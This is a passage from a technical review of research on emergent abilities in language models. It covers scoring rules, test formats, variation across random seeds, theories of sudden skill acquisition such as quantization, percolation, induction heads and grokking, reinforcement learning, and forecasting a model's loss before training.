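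$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/a}$$

With the constants fitted to the Chinchilla experiments, a threshold of 2.2 would correspond to about 0.8 billion parameters, and a threshold of 2.1 to about 2 billion. These figures only illustrate how sensitive the conversion is, because loss also depends on the text and the tokeniser. Predictable text such as computer code lowers the loss, and a tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces raises it, so researchers cannot apply the 2.2 threshold to another developer's models. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on a shared public text and correcting for vocabulary size.

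The evidence for the threshold is also limited, despite the number of models. All 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on the four late-starting tests. None of them used more than about 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so their results are weak evidence of where improvement begins. The claim that size makes no difference to the threshold rests on three training runs. The team also read losses and scores off published charts for Meta's LLaMA models, and most of the points fell on one curve, but those charts covered question answering and common sense, not exams or mathematics. At the start of training, the largest LLaMA model did worse than smaller ones with the same loss, which the team thought might come from smoothing in the charts.

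These curves bend at a loss of 2.2, below which scores climb gradually rather than jumping to their full level. It is also odd that exams and word problems in two languages share a threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that these tests are harder than the other eight, which would explain why improvement starts late but not why it starts at the same loss on all of them.

### What a falling Brier score can hide

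To check whether the scoring rule caused the bend, the team rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option stayed flat and then rose at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score, here summed over all four options, began to improve earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But as with LaMDA, that early improvement can come from less confident guessing. The table shows this effect on four-option questions for three imaginary models, each of which gives the same probabilities on every question.

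| Probabilities for A, B, C and D | Average accuracy | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 25% | 1.50 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 25% | 1.02 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0.75 |

The correct answers in MMLU are spread evenly over the four letters, so a model that ignores the question gets its best Brier score by giving each letter a probability of 25%. That score is $(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$, so a fall towards 0.75 does not show that a model knows any of the answers. A model needs some information about which answer is right to score below 0.75, and the models in this experiment did not do so until their loss reached the threshold.

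A Brier score above 0.75 can also come from overconfidence, though. A model that is right 40% of the time but always completely certain would score 1.2. In this case, accuracy and the probability of the correct option were also at chance, so the score does reflect ignorance.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results, where the jumps had seemed to disappear under the Brier score. They assume that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of answer options, because one score seemed too low otherwise. The four tasks had two, two, four and five options. If the assumption is right, pure guessing would give 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than that, so the ability would still appear only in that model.

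The team reported no continuous measure for GSM8K. They scored those problems by exact match, so the flat start there could still be due to requiring every token to be right.

### Practice with the format

Small models score low on MMLU under both kinds of measure, but the scores don't show why. The Gamayun results hinted that these models may know some of the answers but lack practice with this kind of question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) tested this idea. Training on the test task means using knowledge of what a test involves to shape training. A developer might add instructions to the training text, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. This is within the rules, unlike training on leaked test questions.

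They tested 56 base models, meaning models that had not yet had any fine-tuning, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. To describe the scores they fitted a curve much like the one above, but with training compute in place of loss:

$$A = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta T$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the chance level, $C$ is training compute, and $c_e$ is the value of $\log C$ at which accuracy starts to rise. $T$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of the newer models at equal compute. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

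The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the newer models had no significant advantage, mostly because the older ones improved, many of them from chance to well above it. The Pythia models, whose training text probably contained few questions of this kind, had seemed to gain nothing from scale, but after fine-tuning they followed the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

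Practice also moved the point of emergence. Using only the older models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured MMLU accuracy at several stages of the fine-tuning.

| Practice examples | Compute at which accuracy leaves chance (FLOPs) | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

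R² is the share of the variation in accuracy explained by a straight-line fit against the logarithm of compute. The threshold fell 23-fold, roughly from the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to that of the 410-million-parameter one. At about 300 tokens per question, 64,000 examples contain about 19 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the number the Pythia models were originally trained on. A model seems unlikely to learn much law, medicine and history from so little text. The models probably already had some of the knowledge but could not use it in this format.

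Comparing two ways of asking the same question supports this. Take "What is the capital of Australia?", with Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth as options. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. In the multiple-choice format, which MMLU normally uses, the prompt lists the options beside the letters A to D, and the model has to give the highest probability to "B". This requires both knowledge of the capital and the ability to match an answer to its letter. Small models are poor at this matching and tend to favour A regardless of the question.

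When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put MMLU into the cloze format, the advantage of newer models almost vanished and accuracy rose more smoothly with compute. Testers normally use the cloze format for ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a scene. In that format, newer models had no clear advantage on either test. When the researchers rewrote both tests as multiple-choice questions, newer models led by 11 or 12 points.

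These results are awkward for the argument about scoring. Accuracy, a thresholded measure, gives a fairly smooth curve in the cloze format. The Brier score, a continuous one, still improves sharply between 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs in the multiple-choice format. On MMLU, then, the format does more than the measure to decide whether a curve looks sharp. (The cloze format has drawbacks of its own. A common phrase can beat a rarer one that is correct, and a question like "Which of these is not a mammal?" makes little sense without its options.)

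The table makes it easy to overstate the effect of practice. Fine-tuning moved the threshold but did not remove it, and a straight line fits better partly because of where the threshold is now. Only very small models, such as the two Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, fall below the new threshold of 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so nearly all the points lie on one side of the bend. The GSM8K experiment also cannot separate practice with the format from learning the subject, because a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems presumably learns some mathematics.

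Format alone does not explain another of Du and colleagues' results. RACE, one of their reading tests, uses multiple-choice exam questions and a prompt much like MMLU's, but scores on it rose from the start. The answers to RACE questions are in a passage included in the prompt. Matching an answer to a letter may be manageable when the answer is easy to find, and much harder when the model has to recall something it has only partly learned.

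### The same fact in six formats

If a model stored each fact once and learned each question format separately, then after learning a format it could give any fact it had stored in that format. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this prediction in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, using 105 publicly released checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which are versions of the model saved throughout its training. They tested each checkpoint on 230 simple facts, such as capitals, official languages and the instruments that musicians play, and asked for each fact in six formats. Three formats required the model to produce the answer by continuing a sentence, filling in a blank or replying to an open question. The other three only required it to recognise the answer, by choosing the right option, choosing the wrong one, or judging whether a statement was true.

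The researchers counted a fact as available in a format once the model's probability for the right answer, adjusted for guessing and averaged over ten wordings of the question, rose above 0.6. They counted the model as competent in a format once a quarter of the facts were available in it. A model with a single store of facts should be able to give any fact it knows in any format in which it is competent. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this, the fact was unavailable. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%.

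Moving the cutoff to 0.4 or 0.8 hardly changed the result for the smaller model, though at 0.8 the larger model's figure fell to 33.5%. The team also ran a test without a cutoff, using log probabilities. In the finished 7-billion-parameter model, 23% of the variation came from particular combinations of fact and format, after accounting for how well known the fact was and how hard the format was.

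Facts the model could first produce carried over to other formats far more often than facts it could at first only recognise. Excluding true-or-false judgements, the rates were 40% to 90% for facts it first produced and 3% to 42% for facts it first recognised. This makes sense, since a vague association can be enough to pick Canberra from a list.

A scaling curve for MMLU therefore shows when knowledge becomes usable in one format, and a curve for the same knowledge in another format could rise earlier or later. The result also suggests that mastering the multiple-choice format does not make everything a model knows available, since about half the facts were still missing afterward. However, Elhelo and colleagues studied only simple, mostly well-known facts, and many MMLU questions also require reasoning.

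### Runs that differ only in their random seed

In nearly every scaling curve, each point comes from a single training run. Retraining the same model with a different random seed would change its starting parameters and might change the order in which it reads its data, but researchers rarely check how much that matters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) checked by training small models hundreds of times in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

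In their main experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits. The models wrote the answer from the last digit to the first, with markers to help align the digits. The test used 40-digit numbers, so a model needed a method that worked on longer numbers than it had trained on. The researchers varied the number of layers (the successive stages of the calculation) and of attention heads (units within a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens). They trained 200 models of each size, changing only the random seed.

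At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs failing almost completely and others doing well. Exact match on such long answers could have created that split by itself, so Zhao and colleagues also took the highest loss on any token of each correct answer and averaged it over all the sums. The two clusters remained under this measure, which has no threshold and changes smoothly with the token losses. The researchers chose such a demanding measure because models made few errors per answer, and an average over all the tokens would have hidden them.

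When scores form two clusters, a gradual change in the odds of success can look like a sudden change in ability. For example, a successful run might score 80% and a failed one 5%, while the chance of success rises steadily with model size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | One possible series of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 27.5% | 5% |
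| 3 | 50% | 42.5% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 57.5% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 72.5% | 80% |

The average climbs by 15 points at every step. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 80%, and the jump could come at any of the four steps. Two laboratories could therefore accurately report different thresholds for the same ability. In most of the remaining cases, the curve would go up, down and up again. Researchers can test this explanation by looking for such reversals, which a real threshold at a fixed size should not produce.

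The addition results mostly followed this pattern. As models grew, the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs rose gradually, while the most common score jumped. The one true discontinuity was the abrupt appearance of highly successful runs when models reached three layers or two attention heads. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. That minimum can be well below the size at which most runs succeed, so a curve based on single runs will tend to overestimate the threshold.

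In a second task, counting from one number to another, the average score initially fell as the models got wider because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Chance can therefore make a larger model look worse as well as suddenly better.

### Does resetting one layer stand in for full training?

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so for MMLU, Zhao and colleagues started from trained Qwen2.5 models. They set new random values for the last attention layer and the output layer, which produces token probabilities, then continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU practice questions. They trained 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model on each mixture.

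With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. With 20%, all 80 scored around or above the chance level of 25%. With 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at 25% or more. The loss on the correct answers also formed separate clusters. According to a statistical test, a single cluster would produce such an uneven distribution less than one time in a thousand. The loss on the training text did not split this way. With the same 10% mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above chance every time.

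Copies in the low group scored near zero because they failed to produce a valid option letter. This differs from the failure in the 2022 curves, where small models scored about 25%. The copies differed mainly in whether they relearned the format, and many in the upper group did little more than guess.

Because the copies share all the layers below the reset, the method removes most of the randomness of real training and might make results look too uniform. But the damaged output stage and brief retraining also create an obstacle that an ordinary model may never face, which could make the results look too divided. The experiment shows that chance can determine whether a model learns to answer in a given format, but it does not estimate how often that happens when a developer trains a large model from scratch.

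Some evidence from complete training runs points towards stability. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 full runs of Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. On the four benchmarks where models beat chance, scores were generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs whose loss had spiked suddenly. But runs with similar scores differed in which questions they answered correctly. Agreement on individual questions between two runs of the same size was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

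These models were also too small to settle the question about MMLU. The largest used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly a seventeenth of the compute at which the older models in the practice experiment began to beat chance without fine-tuning. On four harder benchmarks, all 50 runs scored no better than guessing, so they could not split into successes and failures.

Using the same Pythia runs, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, did find a split between runs on narrower tasks. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in the prompt. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive saved checkpoints, so the jump did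 not depend on a thresholded score. These were complete training runs with nothing reset, though the tasks were elementary and the main analysis used a single prompt for each.

The two Pythia results are compatible because a benchmark usually averages over many skills. Suppose a test depends on 100 separate skills, and each run has an even chance of learning each one. Nearly all runs would score between 40 and 60 out of 100, with no visible clusters. If every question depended on the same skill, about half the runs would fail the whole test. Every MMLU question requires the skill of answering with a letter, which may be why MMLU scores form clusters when scores on other tests do not.

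Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in small models that they trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the model should produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training examples for this task fitted both the correct rule and the cruder one. With one mixture of other sentences in the training text, some of the 80 runs scored close to 0% on sentences that distinguish the rules, while others scored 80% to 100%. The effect can therefore occur without resetting a layer, but the language task was artificial and the models had at most six layers.

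Evidence for larger models is sparse. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when the runs used the same data in the same order, although HellaSwag scores were fairly stable. Wide variation alone does not show that scores fall into two clusters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 210 billion tokens. Each run used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, close to the point where MMLU scores begin to rise, but the team has not released the intermediate checkpoints. Several runs on each side of that point would show directly whether MMLU scores form clusters in ordinary training.

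### What the findings cost each side

The loss threshold contradicts Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that jumps disappear under a continuous measure, at least for MMLU and C-Eval. It also undermines Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence by scale, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model crossed the threshold once it was trained on enough text. Scores climb gradually after the threshold, so the comparison with a phase transition looks weaker.

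The practice experiments are stronger evidence against the claim that small models lack the ability. Many of these models apparently had it but could not show it, and a small amount of fine-tuning made their scores follow a much more regular trend. But the scoring rule stayed the same, so it cannot have been the main cause of the sharp rise. The work on individual facts weakens both sides' assumption that a test score tracks a single ability that a model either has or lacks.

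Variation between seeds makes it hard to read a critical scale off a curve with one run per point, as Wei and colleagues did. It supports Schaeffer and colleagues' complaint that such curves contain too few models, but it also challenges their first premise, that the probability of the correct token rises smoothly and predictably as models grow. In the addition experiment, the average over 200 runs roughly followed that pattern, but a developer who trains one large model has only one run, which may land in either cluster.

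## What could make an ability appear suddenly

A scoring rule or an unlucky random seed can make gradual progress look sudden. Neither explains why the probability of the correct token sometimes jumps within a single training run, as it did in the Pythia runs that learned to continue a repeated sequence. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that would produce real jumps, but have tested most of them only in models thousands of times smaller than GPT-3.

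### Skills that a model learns whole

The loss falls smoothly, which is odd if abilities arrive suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) reconcile the two in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* with three assumptions. First, a model's knowledge consists of indivisible skills, each of which it has either learned or not. Second, models learn the most useful skills first, where a skill is more useful if it helps to predict text more often. Third, usefulness follows a power law, so the $k$-th most useful skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

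Suppose each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. Once a model has learned the first $n$ skills, the loss above the floor comes from all the skills it still lacks:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to model size, and the loss follows a power law like the measured ones.

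The formula also shows why nobody would notice a single skill in the loss. The $n$th skill removes about $\alpha/n$ of the loss that remains above the floor. Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha$ at 0.083 for the Pythia models, so the thousandth skill would remove less than 0.01% of it. But a test that depends on that one skill would go from failure to success.

On this account, an ability appears sharply if it depends on one skill, or on several that the model learns at about the same time. It improves gradually if the skills it needs are spread out along the sequence. Extra training on a rare skill should also make the model learn it earlier, which fits the finding that fine-tuning lowered the threshold on MMLU.

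The theory works well on a toy problem designed to match its assumptions. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for the more frequent subtasks, while the average loss over all of them fell smoothly.

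Real language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about ten million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on more than one skill. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can add up to any smooth curve. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run at each size.

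They also tried to find the skills directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how training on each one would change the smallest Pythia model. Some groups made sense, such as tokens that continue a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall with an exponent of about 1.08, and the measured value was 1.24. The uncertainty in that measurement is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but only weakly supports it.

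Later theoretical work keeps only part of this account. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. In that case the loss would still follow a power law, but no subtask would be learned suddenly. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps.

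### Tasks that need several skills at once

A jump can also come from skills that all improve gradually. Suppose a question requires $k$ skills, and the model applies each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. Its chance of applying all $k$ correctly is $q^k$.

This is the same formula as for exact match on a long answer, but here the multiplication happens inside the model, before it produces any output. For example, a multiple-choice question with four options might require eight skills. The model gives the right option a probability of 100% if all eight work, and gives each option 25% if any fails.

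| Reliability of each skill | Chance that all eight work | Accuracy (chance: 25%) | Average Brier score (guessing: 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 70% | 6% | 29% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 43% | 57% | 0.43 |
| 99% | 92% | 94% | 0.06 |

The answer is a single letter, so no answer can earn partial credit, and the Brier score shows the same sudden change as accuracy. Changing the measure therefore doesn't remove this jump, as it would a scoring artefact. Only separate tests of the eight skills would reveal the steady progress behind it. The example assumes that a model with seven working skills does no better than a model with none. If partial understanding let the model rule out one or two options, accuracy would rise sooner.

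*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) makes a more general argument about combinations. It treats each piece of text as requiring a random handful of skills. To tell what a pronoun refers to in a sentence about a protest, for example, a reader may need grammar, an understanding of "because" and some knowledge of city councils. The paper assumes that the scaling laws hold and that a model's misunderstandings fall in step with its excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest achievable value. This excess roughly halves when parameters and data both increase tenfold.

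After a tenfold scale-up, a model should therefore handle pairs of skills about as well as it used to handle single skills, and after another tenfold scale-up it should handle groups of four that well. The formula $q^k$ produces the same pattern, since 90% reliability on one skill, 95% on each of two and 97.5% on each of four all give a success rate of about 90%.

Most of these combinations cannot have appeared in training. With 10,000 skills, there are about $4 \times 10^{14}$ possible groups of four, more than a thousand times the number of tokens in GPT-3's training run. A model that can handle even a tenth of them must be combining skills in new ways. But Arora and Goyal do not predict sudden jumps. They think "slow emergence" is the more accurate term, because performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale. Their theory does not explain how training produces the skills, because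 it takes the fall in loss as given.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) adds a hierarchy of skills, in which a model acquires an advanced skill only after learning all of its prerequisites. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), small image generators learned separate concepts from synthetic pictures. Their ability to combine these concepts in new pictures appeared suddenly because it depended on the product of their progress on each concept.

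### When scattered facts join up

Percolation theory, a branch of mathematics, studies when scattered links join into one large network. Suppose a model has read that men walk, that men can be stoic and that lawyers walk. It could infer that lawyers can be stoic, because "lawyer" connects to "stoic" through "walk" and "man". With few links, most words are in small, separate clusters. Once the number of links passes a critical point, one cluster quickly grows to include a large share of the words, and the model can suddenly infer many pairs it has never seen.

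Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tested this idea using a small transformer (the standard design for language models) and an artificial language with 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. For a class of 90 things and 1,800 properties, the theory predicts a critical number of about 400 links out of the 162,000 possible between them.

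The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects to nearly always doing so. Soon afterwards, it became much better at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences with given words. The loss dropped at the same points, so the scoring rule did not cause these jumps.

Lubana and colleagues proposed percolation to explain a later stage, when the model began to infer which descriptions suit which things. The critical number of links grows with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double the training required. The timing of this stage matched that prediction. But the training required for unscrambling grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, and they could not explain why.

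They propose reserving "emergent" for cases where several tasks improve together because the model has learned a structure they share. This criterion is close to what Krakauer and colleagues require, and it is easier to test in an artificial language, where the researchers know the structure because they built it.

### Induction heads

The best-known example of a mechanism forming abruptly is the induction head, which forms in real language models. An induction head is an attention head that copies from earlier text. If the current token has appeared before, the head predicts whatever Token came after it last time. For example, if "Professor Green" appears in a story and "Professor" appears again later, the head predicts "Green".

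The rule takes two steps, usually in different layers:

1. At every position, one head records which token came just before. The position of "Green" therefore carries the information that it followed "Professor".
2. When the model reads "Professor" again, the induction head finds the position with that record and raises the probability of the token there.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they formed in the models studied between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The training loss has only a small bump during this period. A more specific measure, the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, changes sharply because the model has started to make much better use of earlier text.

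The researchers tested whether the copying circuit causes the improvement or only coincides with it by changing the network's design so that the first step was unnecessary. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never developed, and in deeper models the improvement came earlier. This is good evidence that the circuit causes the improvement, though it is stronger for small models than for large ones. The result also fits the idea of composition, since neither step produces the copying rule alone.

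The heads themselves may change gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many heads slowly became more like induction heads, while their combined effect changed sharply. It also reports that some induction heads later turn into a different kind of head, which contributes more to few-shot learning. The copying rule is therefore only part of the explanation for in-context learning in large models.

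### Grokking

Some small networks fit their training examples perfectly, perform badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get those right too. Power and colleagues named this "grokking" in 2022. A typical task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 makes 7.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network solves this problem. It treats each number as an angle and combines the angles with identities such as

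$$\cos(\theta(a+b)) = \cos(\theta a)\cos(\theta b) - \sin(\theta a)\sin(\theta b)$$

The network's method was to add angles, which wrap around like the hand of a clock. Once researchers knew this, they could measure how much of the method the network had built at each saved checkpoint. The network built it steadily during the long period when test accuracy was poor. Accuracy jumped only when the method was complete and training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with it.

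*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a likely reason for the switch. These experiments use weight decay, which constantly shrinks a network's parameters and so favours solutions that work with smaller ones. A general rule can work with smaller parameters than a long list of memorised sums. This explanation led to a new prediction, which was confirmed, that a network could also switch back from the general rule to memorising.

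Much of this may not apply to large language models, because most of them are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, while a grokking network is trained on the same few examples thousands of times. No study has shown that the quantitative results hold for large language models.

Hidden progress occurs even without repeated data, at least in small models. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and finding routes through networks, and never showed a model the same example twice. On six of the tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training compute and then fell quickly. Similar drops occurred within single training runs.

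The researchers used probes, small classifiers trained to read a given fact off a model's internal activations, to look for intermediate results such as the carried digit. Some of these results were present well before the loss fell. To test whether a trained model that added 16-bit numbers used the carried digit, they erased it from the model's activations. The loss rose from less than one billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction made almost no difference. Erasing another intermediate result from the same model had no effect, so a probe can also find information that a model does not use.

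The effect of list length also supports the composition account. When the task was to find the stretch of a list with the largest total, a plateau followed by a sharp fall appeared with longer lists but not with lists of eight numbers.

### Sudden changes under a smooth loss

If many small jumps add up to a smooth loss, researchers should be able to find them by splitting the loss into parts. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) tracks the loss on each token separately and divides each change in it among different directions in which the parameters were moving. It then groups tokens whose loss changed at the same time and along the same parameter direction.

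In a nine-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers, 97% of the tokens in one group were digits that required a carry. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves produced no group with more than about 52% such digits. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, groups corresponded to points of grammar, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens changed smoothly.

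The groups are convincing as skills but less convincing as sudden breakthroughs. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, but every curve has such a point, and they don't require it to be sharp. In some pairs of groups, one also improved as the other got worse along the same direction. A jump in one component of the loss may therefore leave the model's predictions almost unchanged.

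Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare-style text one character at a time, using five random seeds, and examined its output. Around steps 230 to 250, the number of different misspelled words peaked and then collapsed. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters over the same part of training, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

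Their main statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. They counted the correct words in each stretch of 21 words and calculated the ratio of the variance of these counts to their mean. The ratio was close to 1 early in training, as for rare random events, and later fell below 1, which they took as a sign of new order. But if each word is independently correct with probability $p$, the ratio is $1-p$, so it falls automatically as spelling improves. The same reasoning explains the opposite change in the counts of misspelled words. The peak in misspellings is more interesting, because steady improvement alone would not obviously produce it.

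### What a phase transition requires

In physics, a phase transition involves a control parameter, such as temperature, and an order parameter, which measures some structure in the system, such as the alignment of atoms in a magnet. At a critical value of the control parameter, the order parameter either jumps or starts to rise from zero with a sharp kink. Strictly speaking, a change this abrupt happens only in an infinitely large system. In a finite system, the change is slightly rounded and gets sharper as the system grows. Physicists therefore compare systems of several sizes, a method called finite-size scaling.

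Percolation meets this standard mathematically. According to Hong and Hong, so does at least one theory of grokking, in which Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derived an abrupt transition for a simplified two-layer network. The experiments on trained language models have not met it. Lubana and colleagues identified order parameters and tested predictions of when a change would happen, but did not show that the change becomes sharper in larger systems. Hong and Hong studied a single model size and left finite-size scaling for later work.

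Scaling curves that use model size as the control parameter have a further problem, because researchers cannot also vary size separately to see whether the transition sharpens. Training time or the amount of data would be a better control parameter. Kangaslahti and colleagues call "phase transition" a colloquial term, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses it for any qualitative shift, even a gradual one. The induction-head results qualify in that looser sense, but calling them a phase transition is not further evidence that the change was abrupt.

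### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

All these mechanisms concern training a model to predict text. Today's reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which can raise scores quickly but can only reward answers the model already produces at least occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what reinforcement learning adds to a base model in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

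The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the original 5%. With 100 attempts, the original model solves both problems almost every time, and the trained one still solves only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made existing solutions more reliable and could even narrow the range of problems a model could solve. They tested real language models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

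There have been two main replies. One is that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave credit only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models kept an advantage even with many attempts. The other reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. The trained model learned to solve some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

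Experiments with artificial skills give a clearer answer, because the researchers know what the model could do beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a language model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, each with a meaningless name. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then helped the model with longer chains it had never practised. Practising only single operations did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs. The language model was an ordinary one, but the task was a toy one. In this case, reinforcement learning added a general way of combining skills the model already had.

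On long tasks, a new ability is hard to distinguish from a more reliable one. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete 100 steps without a mistake about once in five billion attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed 37% of the time. Under Yue and colleagues' test, the first model would in principle count as having the ability, given enough attempts, but it would be too unreliable to use.

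## Whether new abilities can be predicted

Developers would like to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. Scaling laws make its loss fairly easy to predict. Its scores on existing tests are much harder to predict, and no method predicts abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) first set out this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on one day. Each task is a tiny part of what a language model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the loss hardly moves. Besides GPT-3's addition, they cite a family of Google models that write computer programs. The share of programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters, after rising very little over the previous hundredfold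 increase in size.

They also describe how an ability can surprise developers, whatever the shape of the curve, by staying hidden until somebody writes the right prompt. A model accepts any text as input, so its developers cannot try everything. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found prompts that got it to discuss any topic.

### Forecasting the score on a known test

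OpenAI made the best-known forecast while training GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first predicted the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. It fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

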